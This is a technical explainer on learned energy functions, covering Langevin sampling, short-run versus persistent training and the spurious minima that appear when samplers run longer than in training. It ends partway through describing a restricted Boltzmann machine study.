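# Spurious minima in learned energy functions optimized beyond their training regime

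## What is a learned energy, and what does it mean to optimize one?

A learned energy is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes a candidate output and returns a single number. Lower numbers mean better or more probable outputs, so a photograph of a flower should get a lower energy than a screen of static. To generate an image, a separate procedure starts from some initial image and changes it step by step to lower the energy, usually adding a little random noise.

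The idea came into machine learning from physics, chiefly through the associative memory network that John Hopfield published in 1982. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in this tradition, the starting state serves as a question and the minimum where the descent stops is the answer. Deep networks have since replaced Hopfield's simple formula. *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* (Song and Kingma, 2021) mentions uses from image generation to reinforcement learning. The reward models that grade chatbots' answers are also energies, with the sign reversed.

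Developers often train an energy with a short search of fixed length, always from the same kind of starting point. A longer search, or one that starts elsewhere, may find spurious minima, which are outputs that have very low energy but no value.

### Energy and probability

An energy E(x) defines a probability density over outputs x, the Boltzmann density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

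The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by Z makes the total one. When the task is to answer a question, the energy takes two arguments, an input x and a candidate answer y. The density of y given x is then exp(−E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z depends on the input.

Nobody can compute Z for a neural network over images. The integral runs over every possible output, and a neural network has no structure that would let anyone solve it on paper. Summing it numerically is also infeasible, because a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a grid that allowed each of them only two values would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points. This difficulty comes from letting almost any network serve as the energy, which is possible because the energy itself need not integrate to one. Song and Kingma count this freedom as the main attraction of these models.

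Comparing two outputs does not require Z, because it cancels: p(a)/p(b) = exp(E(b) − E(a)). An output whose energy is lower by 10 is about 22,000 times as probable per unit of volume. But Z depends on the energy of every possible output, so a deep well of low energy far from any real photograph makes Z larger and lowers the probability of every real photograph. This goes unnoticed because nobody can compute Z.

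### Sampling and minimizing

The slope of the log density also does without Z, which does not depend on x: the gradient of log p(x) is simply −∇E(x). Langevin dynamics, the standard sampler for these models, uses this fact. From a starting point x₀ it repeats the update

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (ε²/2) ∇E(xₖ) + ε zₖ

where ε sets the step size and zₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. The first correction moves the point downhill and the second shakes it. Under some regularity conditions, Song and Kingma note, the distribution of xₖ approaches p(x) as the steps become small and their number grows without limit. That limit is the equilibrium distribution. With steps of a finite size the sampler is slightly off, and an extra test that accepts or rejects each move can remove the error, but many developers leave the test out.

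Without the noise term, the update is plain gradient descent. There is a continuous range between the two. Suppose someone sets the two parts separately, with a downhill step α and a noise level σ:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − α ∇E(xₖ) + σ zₖ

For small steps, this chain settles into a density proportional to exp(−E(x)/T), with temperature T = σ²/(2α). The Langevin values α = ε²/2 and σ = ε give T = 1. As σ shrinks, the density concentrates on the lowest points of the energy, and at σ = 0 the procedure is pure minimization, which descends to the bottom of whichever basin it started in. Sampling from an energy and minimizing it are therefore the same procedure at different noise levels. A sampler can also shift toward minimization while its settings stay fixed. Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, point out that when a network's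 gradients grow large, they overwhelm the noise and the sampler behaves much like gradient descent. When the gradients are very small, the sampler wanders at random.

To make a prediction, one usually holds the input x fixed and minimizes the energy by descending on y. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, warn that on the irregular energy surfaces of real networks, descent may miss the lowest point, so the starting point can strongly affect the answer. Once descent comes to rest, the result no longer depends on when it is read out, a property Krotov and colleagues call asymptotic stability. A run stopped after a fixed number of steps may not have this property.

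The mixing time of a sampler is the smallest number of steps that brings the distribution of the chain within some small fixed distance of equilibrium, whatever the starting point. It can be enormous for an energy with several separate wells. To cross from one well to another, the chain must climb the barrier between them against the gradient, which it can do only through noise, and each additional unit of barrier height multiplies the expected wait by roughly 2.7. *A Tale of Two Flows* (2022), a paper on speeding up such samplers with a second model, calls convergence in many cases "hopeless" for this reason, since chains that start in different places never mix. Short-run sampling means sampling for a fixed number of steps well below the mixing time. Long-run sampling uses many more steps than training did, though even a long run may fall short of the mixing time.

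### Lowering the energy of data and raising the energy of samples

The older of the two main training routes is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network's parameters θ until the training data are as probable as possible. The derivation takes three lines:

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

∇θ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ exp(−E(x)) (−∇θE(x)) dx = −(average of ∇θE over samples from p)

∇θ(average loss) = (average of ∇θE over data) − (average of ∇θE over samples from p)

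Here the loss is −log p(x). The middle line replaces an intractable integral with an average that can be estimated from samples. Stepping against the gradient in the last line lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of samples drawn from the current model, called negative samples. When the model's distribution equals that of the data, the two averages cancel and learning stops.

In this rule, only the negative samples raise the energy of bad outputs, apart from any effect of the network generalizing from one point to another. *Confronting the Partition Function*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes these samples as points to which the model assigns high probability; older papers called them "fantasy particles". If a bad output has low energy but the sampler never goes near it, it does not become a negative sample, and the rule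 may leave its energy low.

Exact training would require running a new chain past the mixing time for every update of the network. That takes too much computation, so developers cut the chains short. Song and Kingma warn that truncated chains bias the gradient and that the resulting model may not capture the data distribution faithfully. Which errors remain depends a good deal on where the chains start.

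### Three ways to start the chains

The textbook method is to start a sampling chain from random noise at every update. This requires no assumption about where the data lie, but the chain has the farthest to travel. For a restricted Boltzmann machine (an early energy model with two layers of units) on a small image patch, *Confronting the Partition Function* suggests perhaps 100 steps per update of Gibbs sampling, which redraws the variables in turn. If developers stop the chain early, the energy may fit the path from noise to data and little else.

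Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed starting the chain at the training data instead and running it for just one step. If the model were perfect, the data would already be at equilibrium, and a chain started there would not drift on average. Any systematic drift in the first step therefore indicates an error in the model, which the update corrects. Hinton wanted to reduce computation, but also to avoid equilibrium samples, which come from all over the model's distribution and vary so much that they obscure the learning signal. He noted in a footnote that a chain that mixes very slowly also drifts little, however wrong the model is, so contrastive divergence can be small even when the model is poor.

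Contrastive divergence misses two kinds of error in the learned energy. Short chains started at data points do not reach low-energy regions far from the data, so training does not raise the energy there. Hinton, Welling and Mnih also observed in *Wormholes Improve Contrastive Divergence* (2003) that if the data form clusters with almost nothing in between, short chains cannot move samples from one cluster to another, so training cannot get the clusters' relative energies right.

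With persistent chains, each update continues the chains from where the previous update left them instead of restarting them. *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient* (Tieleman, 2008) introduced the method to deep learning as persistent contrastive divergence; Laurent Younes had published it in the statistics literature a decade before. The method works because one small update barely changes the energy, so a chain that was close to equilibrium remains close and needs only a few more steps. Over 50,000 updates of 20 steps each, a chain makes a million steps, which gives it time to reach regions that a fresh short chain would miss. A common refinement stores many past states in a replay buffer and starts new chains from a random selection of them.

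According to *Confronting the Partition Function*, this makes persistent training more resistant to false low-energy regions, but not immune. If the network changes faster than the chains can mix, the samples lag behind. In the chapter's example, a model of handwritten digits produces only sevens at one update and, once training has made sevens less likely, only nines at the next. The chapter adds that there is no known formal test of whether the chains are mixing between updates. It recommends judging a finished model by new chains from random starts, because many versions of the network have shaped the stored chains, which can make the model look better than it is.

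### Training on the endpoint of a descent

The second route dispenses with probability. In unrolled training the developer runs a few steps of descent on the energy, compares the endpoint with the right answer, and adjusts the network so that the next descent ends closer. Dai and Du present a method called Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization (IREM) as the standard case. Given an input x with right answer y, it begins from a candidate ŷ₀ and makes n updates:

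ŷₖ₊₁ = ŷₖ − η ∇E(x, ŷₖ)

loss = ‖ŷₙ − y‖²

The gradient here is with respect to the candidate. To reduce the loss, training must differentiate through the descent, which takes a lot of computation. In practice, IREM differentiates only through the final update.

The loss refers to the place where the descent ends and never to the value of the energy there. Adding up the updates makes the consequence plain. The loss is zero exactly when

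η [∇E(x, ŷ₀) + … + ∇E(x, ŷₙ₋₁)] = ŷ₀ − y

This sum does not include the gradient at the final point, y. A network can therefore satisfy the condition perfectly while the energy still slopes at the right answer, in which case step n + 1 moves the candidate away from it. IREM partly guards against this by starting some optimization runs from a replay buffer of earlier endpoints and others from random points, so that runs starting near the answer are also trained to end near it. Dai and Du still caution that training with a finite number of steps does not by itself guarantee that longer optimization improves predictions.

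### The training regime and the spurious minimum

Both routes thus shape the energy through one particular way of searching it. The training regime consists of that search's starting points, number of steps, step size and noise level, along with the inputs x on which the developer ran it. Changing any of these at test time takes the energy outside its regime, even though the network is the same. Ordinary evaluation seldom changes them. *EBMs Trained with Maximum Likelihood are Generator Models Trained with a Self-adverserial Loss* (2021) notes that developers usually draw samples from a finished model with the same Langevin dynamics, typically for the same number of steps. Good samples drawn this way are evidence about how the energy behaves within its regime, but only weak evidence about where its minima lie.

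A spurious minimum is a low-energy point that does not correspond to good data or to a correct answer. An energy that Krotov and colleagues discuss provides a small example that one can solve by hand. Take two data points, at −1 and +1 on a line, and let

E(x) = −(1/β) log[exp(−β(x − 1)²) + exp(−β(x + 1)²)]

where β controls how narrow the wells are. For large β there are two minima, close to the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives x = tanh(2βx), and for β of ½ or less this equation has the single solution x = 0. The two wells have then merged into one, with its bottom exactly halfway between the data points. If the data points were two portraits, the lowest-energy image would be one face superimposed on the other.

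Research on associative memory uses "spurious" more broadly, for any minimum that matches no stored pattern. A convincing portrait of a person who does not exist is spurious in that sense. Krotov and colleagues treat the first appearance of such minima as a sign that a model has begun to generalize. The portrait is not spurious by the definition above, which depends on whether the output is good, because a new output can be good.

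As early as 2002, Hinton acknowledged that a model trained on one-step chains might by accident give high probability to "distant and unvisited parts of the data space". He thought this unlikely as long as the surface was smooth and the data fixed both its height and its curvature nearby, and he suggested long sampling runs without data to find and remove such regions. He was writing about combinations of fairly simple models. The remaining question is what energies deep networks assign to points outside their training regime, which people can reach by searching much harder than training did.

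## What does training with short runs actually fit?

An energy with a single adjustable number already shows how short training runs can put a minimum in the wrong place. Let x be a point on a line, and let

E(x) = (x − m)²/2

This is a bowl with its lowest point at m, and m is the only thing that training can change. The data average 10, so a good fit would put m at 10. The sampling chains always start at 0, and each step moves x 10% of the way toward m. The calculation can ignore noise, which averages out of the mean endpoint. After K steps,

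mean endpoint = m(1 − 0.9ᴷ)

The derivative of E with respect to m is m − x. Its average over the data is m − 10, and its average over the samples is m minus the mean endpoint of the chains. The maximum-likelihood rule therefore raises m when the mean endpoint is below 10, lowers it when the mean endpoint is above, and stops when the two are equal. With ten steps the factor in brackets is 0.651, so training stops at m = 10/0.651 = 15.35.

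The ten-step samples now average exactly 10, so training no longer changes the energy. But the bottom of the bowl is at 15.35. A run of twenty steps ends at 13.49, and a run to convergence ends at the bottom. Ten steps from a start at 20 end at 16.97. Even a chain that starts at the data mean drifts to 13.49 after ten steps. The density exp(−E)/Z is about 1.7 million times as high at 15.35 as at 10.

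The error depends on how many steps training used:

| Training steps K | Learned minimum m | Endpoint after 2K steps from 0 | Endpoint after K steps from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.00 | 19.00 | 28.00 |
| 5 | 24.42 | 15.90 | 21.81 |
| 10 | 15.35 | 13.49 | 16.97 |
| 20 | 11.38 | 11.22 | 12.43 |
| 50 | 10.05 | 10.05 | 10.10 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In every row, K steps from 0 end at 10, so a developer who tests the energy only with the same K-step runs used in training would see no difference between the rows.

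The fixed, distant start matters as much as the short run. If the chains start at the data, as in contrastive divergence, their mean endpoint equals 10 only when m is 10, however few steps they take. Persistent chains also give the right answer here, because they keep drifting until they reach the minimum. You can't always tell from a method's name where its chains start. In a course project report, *Clarifying MCMC-based training of modern EBMs* (2022), Gagnon and Lajoie argue that two influential papers described their training as contrastive divergence although their replay buffers began as random noise.

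### Matching averages instead of placing minima

The stopping condition in the bowl example holds for any energy that someone trains this way. Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, studied it for convolutional networks on images. (MCMC, or Markov chain Monte Carlo, is the family of samplers to which Langevin dynamics belongs.) They started every chain from uniform noise, ran a fixed number of Langevin steps, between 5 and 100, and updated the network as if the endpoints were fair samples from the model. If training converges, it converges to weights θ for which

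average of ∇θE over the data = average of ∇θE over the K-step endpoints

The equilibrium distribution does not appear in this equation.

The equation is easiest to interpret when the energy is a weighted sum of fixed features, E(x) = −θ₁h₁(x) − θ₂h₂(x) − …, because the derivative with respect to each weight is then minus the corresponding feature. Training stops when each feature has the same average over the endpoints as over the data, which statisticians call moment matching. In the bowl example the only feature is x itself, so training matches only the mean. A deep network has one feature for every weight, and the features change as the weights change. Nijkamp and colleagues call matching the averages of these features generalized moment matching. Matching so many averages can make the endpoints look very much like the data, but it does not constrain where a longer run would go.

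They summarize the outcome as "a wrong sampler of a wrong model". The sampler is wrong because it stops long before equilibrium, and the model is wrong because it learned from that sampler's output as if it were a fair sample. The two errors compensate for each other at step K.

In their geometric picture, each probability distribution is a point on a map with two curves. The first contains every equilibrium distribution that an energy of the given form can have. The second contains every distribution whose feature averages match those of the data. The curves cross at one point, the maximum-likelihood model that exact training would find. A short-run chain starts from uniform noise, which lies on the first curve because a flat energy produces it. The chain then moves toward the equilibrium of the trained energy, an "unreachable target" that lies on the same curve but past the crossing. After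 K steps, it stops on the second curve, where its feature averages match those of the data.

In the bowl example, suppose that the data follow a bell curve with mean 10 and variance 1, and that the chains include the usual Langevin noise for this step size. The ten-step endpoints then follow a bell curve with the same mean and variance 0.92. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(a‖b) measures how badly a distribution b describes samples from a, and is zero when the two are identical. D(endpoints‖data) is 0.0015, a difference very few experiments could detect, while D(data‖trained equilibrium) is 14.3.

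For energies built from fixed features, Nijkamp and colleagues show that these divergences add up like the squared sides of a right triangle:

D(endpoints‖trained equilibrium) = D(endpoints‖crossing) + D(crossing‖trained equilibrium)

They infer that developers should use as many steps as their compute allows. With the energy fixed, more steps shrink the left side, and neither term on the right can exceed it. This supports the recommendation but doesn't prove it, because retraining with more steps also changes the energy. A similar identity shows that, among endpoint distributions with the right averages, the more spread-out ones lie closer to the crossing, so they recommend starting from uniform noise when K is small.

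### Why extra training steps may only shorten each step

In the bowl example, longer training runs cured the problem because the steepness of the bowl was fixed. A neural network can also learn a different steepness. Replace the bowl with a ramp, E(x) = −vx, where the slope v is the only thing that training can change, and put the data at a distance R from the start. With step size α, every step moves x by αv, so after K steps the chain is at αvK. The derivative of E with respect to v is −x, and the training gradient is

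(average over data) − (average over samples) = −R + αvK

Training increases v while the chains fall short of R and reduces it when they overshoot. It stops when

(αv) × K = R

Step length times the number of steps, K, equals the distance R from the start to the data. If the developer doubles K and retrains, the slope halves, each step becomes half as long, and the chain ends in the same place. Because the ramp has no minimum, a run twice as long as the training run ends at 2R, whatever the value of K.

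A bowl of adjustable steepness, E(x) = a(x − m)²/2, is an intermediate case between the ramp and the fixed bowl. If every data point equals 10, training with 100 steps can stop at m = 15.35 with a = 0.105, because in a bowl roughly a tenth as steep, the chain travels as far in 100 steps as it previously did in ten. The extra steps also make it possible for training to stop at a minimum very close to 10, which is the right answer, but they don't guarantee it.

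The *Anatomy* paper by Nijkamp and colleagues found the same rule in image models whose chains started from noise and had little noise added at each step. In these models, R is the average distance between a noise image and a photograph, and the paths between them are nearly straight. Updates tended to steepen the surface when the chains fell short and ended at higher energy than the data, and to flatten it when the chains went too deep. These updates alternated within a few training batches, which kept training stable but did not bring the chains closer to equilibrium. The network fitted only the burn-in path, which a chain follows before it settles.

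The short-run study contains figures with which one can check the rule, although it does not present them for this purpose. The researchers trained the same small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs, with six different numbers of steps:

| Training steps K | Average gradient magnitude | K × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.78 | 39 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 39 |
| 25 | 1.76 | 44 |
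| 50 | 0.97 | 49 |
| 75 | 0.65 | 49 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 49 |

While K grows twentyfold, the product in the last column grows by about a quarter. Its size also roughly matches the distance from noise to an image. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a uniform noise image lies 32 units from a plain grey one and a little over 40 from a typical photograph. If these runs used the update in the published code, which adds the whole gradient at every step, the product is the length of the path each run takes.

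More steps improved the images. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much generated images differ from real ones, fell from 213 at five steps to 64 at 100. But better images are not evidence that the chains have come closer to equilibrium.

The rule depends on low noise. With larger noise and long chains, the energy must pull samples back toward the data against constant random kicks, and the *Anatomy* paper reports that the gradient then settles in proportion to the noise instead of to R/K. Low noise also removes the good result that the fixed bowl gave for persistent chains and chains started at the data. Without much noise, these chains descend and easily find points with lower energy than the data, so training flattens the surface and the energy tends toward a constant.

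### What remains of the starting point after K steps

Agoritsas, Catania and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the effects of non-convergent MCMC in the training of Energy-Based Models*, made the argument exact for energies in general. They began with a standard expansion of the distribution of a chain after k steps:

pₖ = p_eq + Σⱼ cⱼ exp(−k/τⱼ) uⱼ

Here p_eq is the equilibrium distribution. Each remaining term is a deviation from equilibrium left over from the starting distribution. The pattern of the deviation is uⱼ, its initial amount is cⱼ, and τⱼ is the time it takes to shrink by a factor of about 2.7. They call the longest of these times the mixing time. In the bowl example, the mean has only one such term, −m × 0.9ᴷ, which has a τ of 9.5 steps. Training with ten steps, slightly more than one mixing time by this definition, still left 35% of the original displacement.

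Their main theorem assumes that training has reached a point where its gradient is zero. The samples then reproduce the data's averages of ∇θE exactly, provided that the sampler uses the same update rule, the same starting distribution and the same number of steps as in training. This half of the theorem restates the stopping condition and would hold for any sampler. The expansion adds a formula for the error when someone changes the procedure. For a run of k′ steps from a new start, after training with k steps, the error in the averages is

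Σⱼ gⱼ [cⱼ(new start) exp(−k′/τⱼ) − cⱼ(training start) exp(−k/τⱼ)]

where gⱼ is the contribution of pattern uⱼ to the averages. If the procedure is unchanged, the two terms in the bracket cancel. If k′ is very large, the term for the new start vanishes and the term for the training start remains. To match the data at step k, training had to shift the equilibrium by just enough to offset the traces present at that step. A longer run removes the traces but not the shift. In the bowl example the trace at step ten was −5.35, and the minimum sits 5.35 too high.

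The formula for changed procedures requires that the chain can eventually reach every state and that it is reversible, meaning that at equilibrium it makes each move as often as its reverse. Langevin dynamics with finite steps and no accept–reject test is only approximately reversible, so the formula is a good approximation for most image models.

A second theorem covers training that stops before the gradient reaches zero. Sampling with the training procedure then gives an error in each average equal to the remaining gradient. When that gradient is small, the error in a given average vanishes at some number of steps near k, and that number moves toward k as training continues. So the better trained the energy is, the closer its best run length is to k. Agoritsas and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 150 steps and found that its images scored best at 150 steps. They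 confirmed the effect in Boltzmann machines.

A value of k that is large enough early in training can be too small later, because the mixing time grows as the energy learns more structure. *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane, 2021) found that training often begins near equilibrium and leaves it once the mixing time exceeds k.

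### A Gaussian model with an exact solution

One of the two solvable models in the 2023 analysis is a Gaussian, which separates into independent directions. Along one direction the energy is E(x) = Jx²/2, and training adjusts J. The minimum is always at 0, where it should be, so the only possible error is in the width of the well. At equilibrium the variance is 1/J. If the chains start with variance V₀ and run for a time k, which in this model is continuous, their variance is

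V(k) = V₀ exp(−2Jk) + (1/J)(1 − exp(−2Jk))

The first part is what remains of the starting spread, and the second is the spread added by the noise. Training stops when V(k) equals the variance of the data.

If the data have variance 1, training sets J so that the chains have variance exactly 1 at the end of a training-length run. Suppose the chains start too wide, with V₀ = 4, and run for k = 0.5. Solving the equation gives J = 1.96, so the equilibrium variance is 0.51, about half what it should be. The well has to be too narrow to shrink the wide starting distribution quickly enough. Running the sampler twice as long therefore gives a variance of 0.58 instead of 1. If all chains instead start at exactly 0 and run for k = 1, J is 0.80 and the equilibrium variance is 1.26, because the chains can spread out in time only if the well is too wide.

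If the run is too short, no valid solution exists. Agoritsas and colleagues prove that k must exceed half the difference between the data variance and V₀. With no energy at all, noise alone raises the variance from V₀ to V₀ + 2k. If that is still below the data variance, the energy has to push the chains outward, which requires a negative J. This turns the energy well into a hill, so exp(−E) has no finite integral and training diverges. Nijkamp and colleagues note a related limit in image models, where the matching equation may have no solution for small K unless they add noise to the training images. They used five times as much noise for 5 steps as for 100.

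Shorter runs reduce the computation per update, but in the Gaussian model J then needs more updates to settle. Besides distorting the widths of the learned well, the starting distribution can leave its axes at an angle to those of the data if the starting points are correlated across directions.

Image chains that start from uniform noise resemble the wide-start case, because photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. In that case the Gaussian model predicts wells that are too narrow, and experiments on one- and two-dimensional toy data agree. In the short-run study, the chains' endpoints closely matched the true density and the learned energy had its wells in the right places, but the energy's scale was so large that the density it defines concentrated around the single lowest point. *Anatomy* reports the same for two-dimensional data with 100 steps and noise far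 below the scale of the data.

These toy examples and the bowl show two different faults, and the matching condition rules out neither. An energy can have minima in the right places but assign them the wrong probabilities, as in the Gaussian model, or it can have a minimum where there are no data.

### Keeping the run and discarding the energy

Nijkamp and colleagues defend short-run training by treating the K-step sampling process as the model and discarding the energy's equilibrium distribution. The process turns a noise image z into a picture, so they treat it as a K-layer generator in which each Langevin step is a layer and z is a hidden code for the picture. Their argument doesn't require the chain to converge, or even require the energy's density to be the distribution it would converge to.

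The short-run sampler generated images well for its time. With 100 steps, its Fréchet Inception Distance was 23 on photographs of faces, against 33 for a generative adversarial network and 79 for a variational autoencoder, two standard kinds of image generator. It could also do things that an equilibrium sampler cannot. When the researchers gradually blended two noise images, the output changed smoothly from one face to another. By searching for the noise image that would produce a given photograph, they could reconstruct photographs that the model had not seen in training, with smaller errors than either competitor. Both experiments depend on the chain's failure to mix, since the output of a chain that had mixed would no longer be determined by its starting noise.

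The statistical case for training with short runs is reasonable but limited. If the data came from a K-step process of this kind, the estimated weights would centre on the true ones given enough data. The estimate would not be the most precise possible, because the training rule follows the gradient of the energy's likelihood rather than that of the K-step process. Matching the averages of ∇θE also doesn't guarantee that the samples match the data in other properties. Agoritsas and colleagues point out that convergent training would match the same averages no better, and that either method could do better on other properties.

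Recent papers still take this view. *Learning Graph Energies for Finite-Time Generation* (2026) goes further and designs its method around the fixed run. It keeps an existing sampler's starting distribution and proposed moves, and learns only an energy that determines which moves to accept, using an objective defined on the output after K steps. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) trains a larger image model with a fixed start and a fixed number of Langevin steps. It notes that the distribution of endpoints is well defined under these conditions, and calls the sampler "efficient but biased".

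With short-run training, a lower energy no longer indicates a more probable or better output. In the bowl example, the energy is far lower at 15.35 than at any typical data point. The K-step process does have a probability density, but computing it would require integrating over all the starting images that could have led to a given picture. Agoritsas and colleagues therefore advise caution in using such energies to interpret data, and *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) denies that models trained with very short, restarted chains are true energy-based models of the data.

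Users also lose the freedom to change how they search. They cannot count on a longer run to improve a sample, and Nijkamp and colleagues found that images became oversaturated when sampling went past the training length. Users cannot expect a small improvement when they start from an existing picture, unless training included such starts. Adding two energies to find outputs that satisfy both is one of the traditional attractions of energy-based models, but it creates a new descent path that no training run has matched to any data. Nijkamp and colleagues wrote that their ultimate aim was still to learn valid energy-based models, and that they hoped the short-run method would help.

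## What appears when the sampler runs longer or starts somewhere new?

In 2019, Nijkamp and colleagues took image energies that produced realistic pictures in short runs and ran the sampler for longer. In the main experiment of their *Anatomy* paper (AAAI 2020), they trained a convolutional network on photographs of flowers, with 100 Langevin steps from noise at every update. They then started new chains at real photographs and ran them for much longer. The photographs turned into oversaturated images with much lower energy than the data.

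A chain that starts at a photograph can drift away even though it has no distance to cover. The same thing happened in the bowl example, where a chain that started at the data mean drifted away because short-run training had left the data on a slope. Neither coarse steps nor the type of network explains the drift. The researchers used the accept–reject test that corrects for coarse steps. When they trained the same type of network with persistent chains, more steps and carefully chosen noise, long chains from photographs still ended in realistic flowers.

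Nijkamp and colleagues also ran long chains on networks that other groups had trained, including a 2018 energy for flower photographs and the energy for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from Du and Mordatch's *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (2019). Both gave unrealistic images. So did the critic of a generative adversarial network, which scores images for realism during training, although its developers had never meant it to define a probability density. Nijkamp and colleagues concluded that all earlier convolutional energies had this defect and that nobody seemed to have noticed. Their evidence is the images themselves, which show where the chains end up. The text gives no quality score or step count for the long runs, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the chains get there.

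Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so the researchers repeated the comparison on two distributions in the plane, where they could draw the learned density beside the true one. The data had a standard deviation of 0.15 in their narrowest direction. The short-run version used 100 steps from noise with ε = 0.01. Random perturbations of that size move a point only about 0.1 in each direction over a whole run, so most of the movement has to come from the gradient. As in the toy experiments of the short-run study, the endpoints reproduced the true density, but the density defined by the energy was far too concentrated. With persistent chains, 500 steps and ε = 0.125, the learned density closely matched the true one.

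Nijkamp and colleagues regard oversaturation as the high-dimensional form of this concentration. The comparison accounts for only part of the image result, because an overly concentrated density can still peak at a good output, whereas the long image chains ended at bad ones.

### The claim of "no spurious modes"

Du and Mordatch had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about their own energy functions. They trained with a replay buffer, starting 95% of the chains from stored samples and the rest from uniform noise. In their introduction, they say the models have "no spurious modes", and they suggest that the negative samples help remove spurious minima.

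Their main evidence is a test with images from outside the training data. They compared the likelihoods that a model assigns to CIFAR-10 test photographs with those it assigns to other kinds of image. The score, known as AUROC, is the chance that a random photograph gets a higher likelihood than a random image of the other kind, so guessing gives 0.5. They ran the same test on PixelCNN++ and Glow, two image models that can compute exact likelihoods:

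| Other images | PixelCNN++ | Glow | Energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Textures | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Single colour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Uniform noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blends of two photographs | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The energy model did better than its two competitors, but these figures do not support the absolute claim. In 70% of the pairs, a single-colour image got a lower energy than a real photograph. The perfect score on noise is unsurprising, because some of the training chains began there and the energy had to slope down from noise toward the data. Excluding noise, the energy model averages 0.53, barely better than guessing. This kind of test also covers only images chosen in advance, so it cannot detect a deep well anywhere else.

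The other tests used short chains. Du and Mordatch started the sampler at test photographs and found that most hardly changed, although the depicted object changed in about 10% of cases. They inferred that the energy probably has a well at each photograph that stayed put. But a photograph on a gentle slope would also hardly change over a limited number of steps. They also argued that the energy's own density probably matched the data, because the sampler's endpoints appeared to. But short-run training can produce matching endpoints whether or not the chains have mixed.

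Du and Mordatch note that many sampling steps produce more saturated images. They attribute this to "low temperature modes", which they say are saturated in likelihood models generally. Both papers therefore report the same result from long runs but interpret it differently. The published algorithm sets the noise level separately from the downhill step, so the chain may run at a low temperature and settle at the lowest points of the energy even if those points hold little of the total probability. The model could then still be a good probability density, but its lowest points would be bad images, which is what matters to anyone who minimizes the energy. The explanation also fits the flower experiment poorly, because the Langevin equation in *Anatomy* has a temperature of 1.

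### Image quality over a million steps

In *EBM Life Cycle*, Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) took the measurements that the 2019 experiment lacked. Two of them had also worked on *Anatomy*, so this is not an independent replication. They trained separate energies for sampling runs of different lengths and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID; lower is better) as the chains progressed.

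Chains for the short-run energy started from images made by a second network trained alongside it. The energy's samples were best at around 250 steps. The researchers designed another energy for runs of about 2,000 steps, to clean up images that an attacker had altered to mislead a classifier. During training, they ran stored chains for another 100 steps at each update and restarted them often enough that a chain lasted about 2,000 steps on average. This second energy's samples kept a reasonable FID for roughly that long. Both energies eventually produced defective images when chains ran past the range each energy was tuned for. So if training continues chains across updates and the network changes slowly enough, the energy can stay reliable for about as long as a whole chain lasts, not just for the number of steps in one update.

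For a third energy, the researchers corrected the network using only samples that had already run for at least 50,000 steps. Between 100,000 and a million steps, FID rose from 49.2 to 51.7 on CIFAR-10 and from 37.4 to 45.9 on faces, but fell from 82.3 to 77.8 on ImageNet. They computed these scores from only 5,000 images, which inflates FID, so the scores are not comparable with those computed from the usual 50,000. Some of the million-step images were still visibly oversaturated or distorted. Collapse in long runs is therefore avoidable, although avoiding it here meant accepting mediocre image quality.

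Hill and colleagues also ran chains of 100,000 steps on two models from other research groups: Glow and an energy derived from a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. The chains started at CIFAR-10 photographs and drifted to unrealistic images on both models. Glow's developers trained it on exact likelihoods, without a sampler. If its density is to blame, short sampling runs during training are not the only cause of bad energies.

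That reading is open to doubt because Glow can generate exact samples from its own density without running a chain, and a chain that had mixed would produce samples from the same distribution. If the long chain ends in images that direct sampling almost never produces, it has not reached equilibrium, and its endpoints do not represent the density. The result would still matter to someone searching for high-probability images, since the search ended in bad ones.

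The result for the diffusion-based energy is also disputed. According to Hill and colleagues, its developers reported a successful evaluation over 100,000 steps, but ran only 100 steps on each of 1,000 different energies, one for each noise level. Hill and colleagues call the 100,000-step figure very misleading because no single energy was tested for more than 100 steps. They could not test the 1,000-level version because its code was not public, so they used one with six noise levels.

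### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine is simple enough that researchers can vary the length of the training run over a wide range and then sample for far longer. It has visible units v, one for each pixel, and hidden units h, all of them 0 or 1. Its energy is

E(v, h) = −Σ vᵢwᵢₐhₐ − Σ bᵢvᵢ − Σ cₐhₐ

where training adjusts the weights w and the biases b and c. One sampling step redraws all the hidden units given the pixels, and then all the pixels given the hidden units.

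In their 2021 study, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane trained such machines with 500 hidden units on 10,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits. They started the training chains at random and ran them for k steps per update, where k was 10, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 10,000. Each machine received about 200,000 updates, which took less than an hour for k = 10 and about two days for k = 10,000. They saved copies during training and sampled from each copy for up to 100,000 steps, starting at random.

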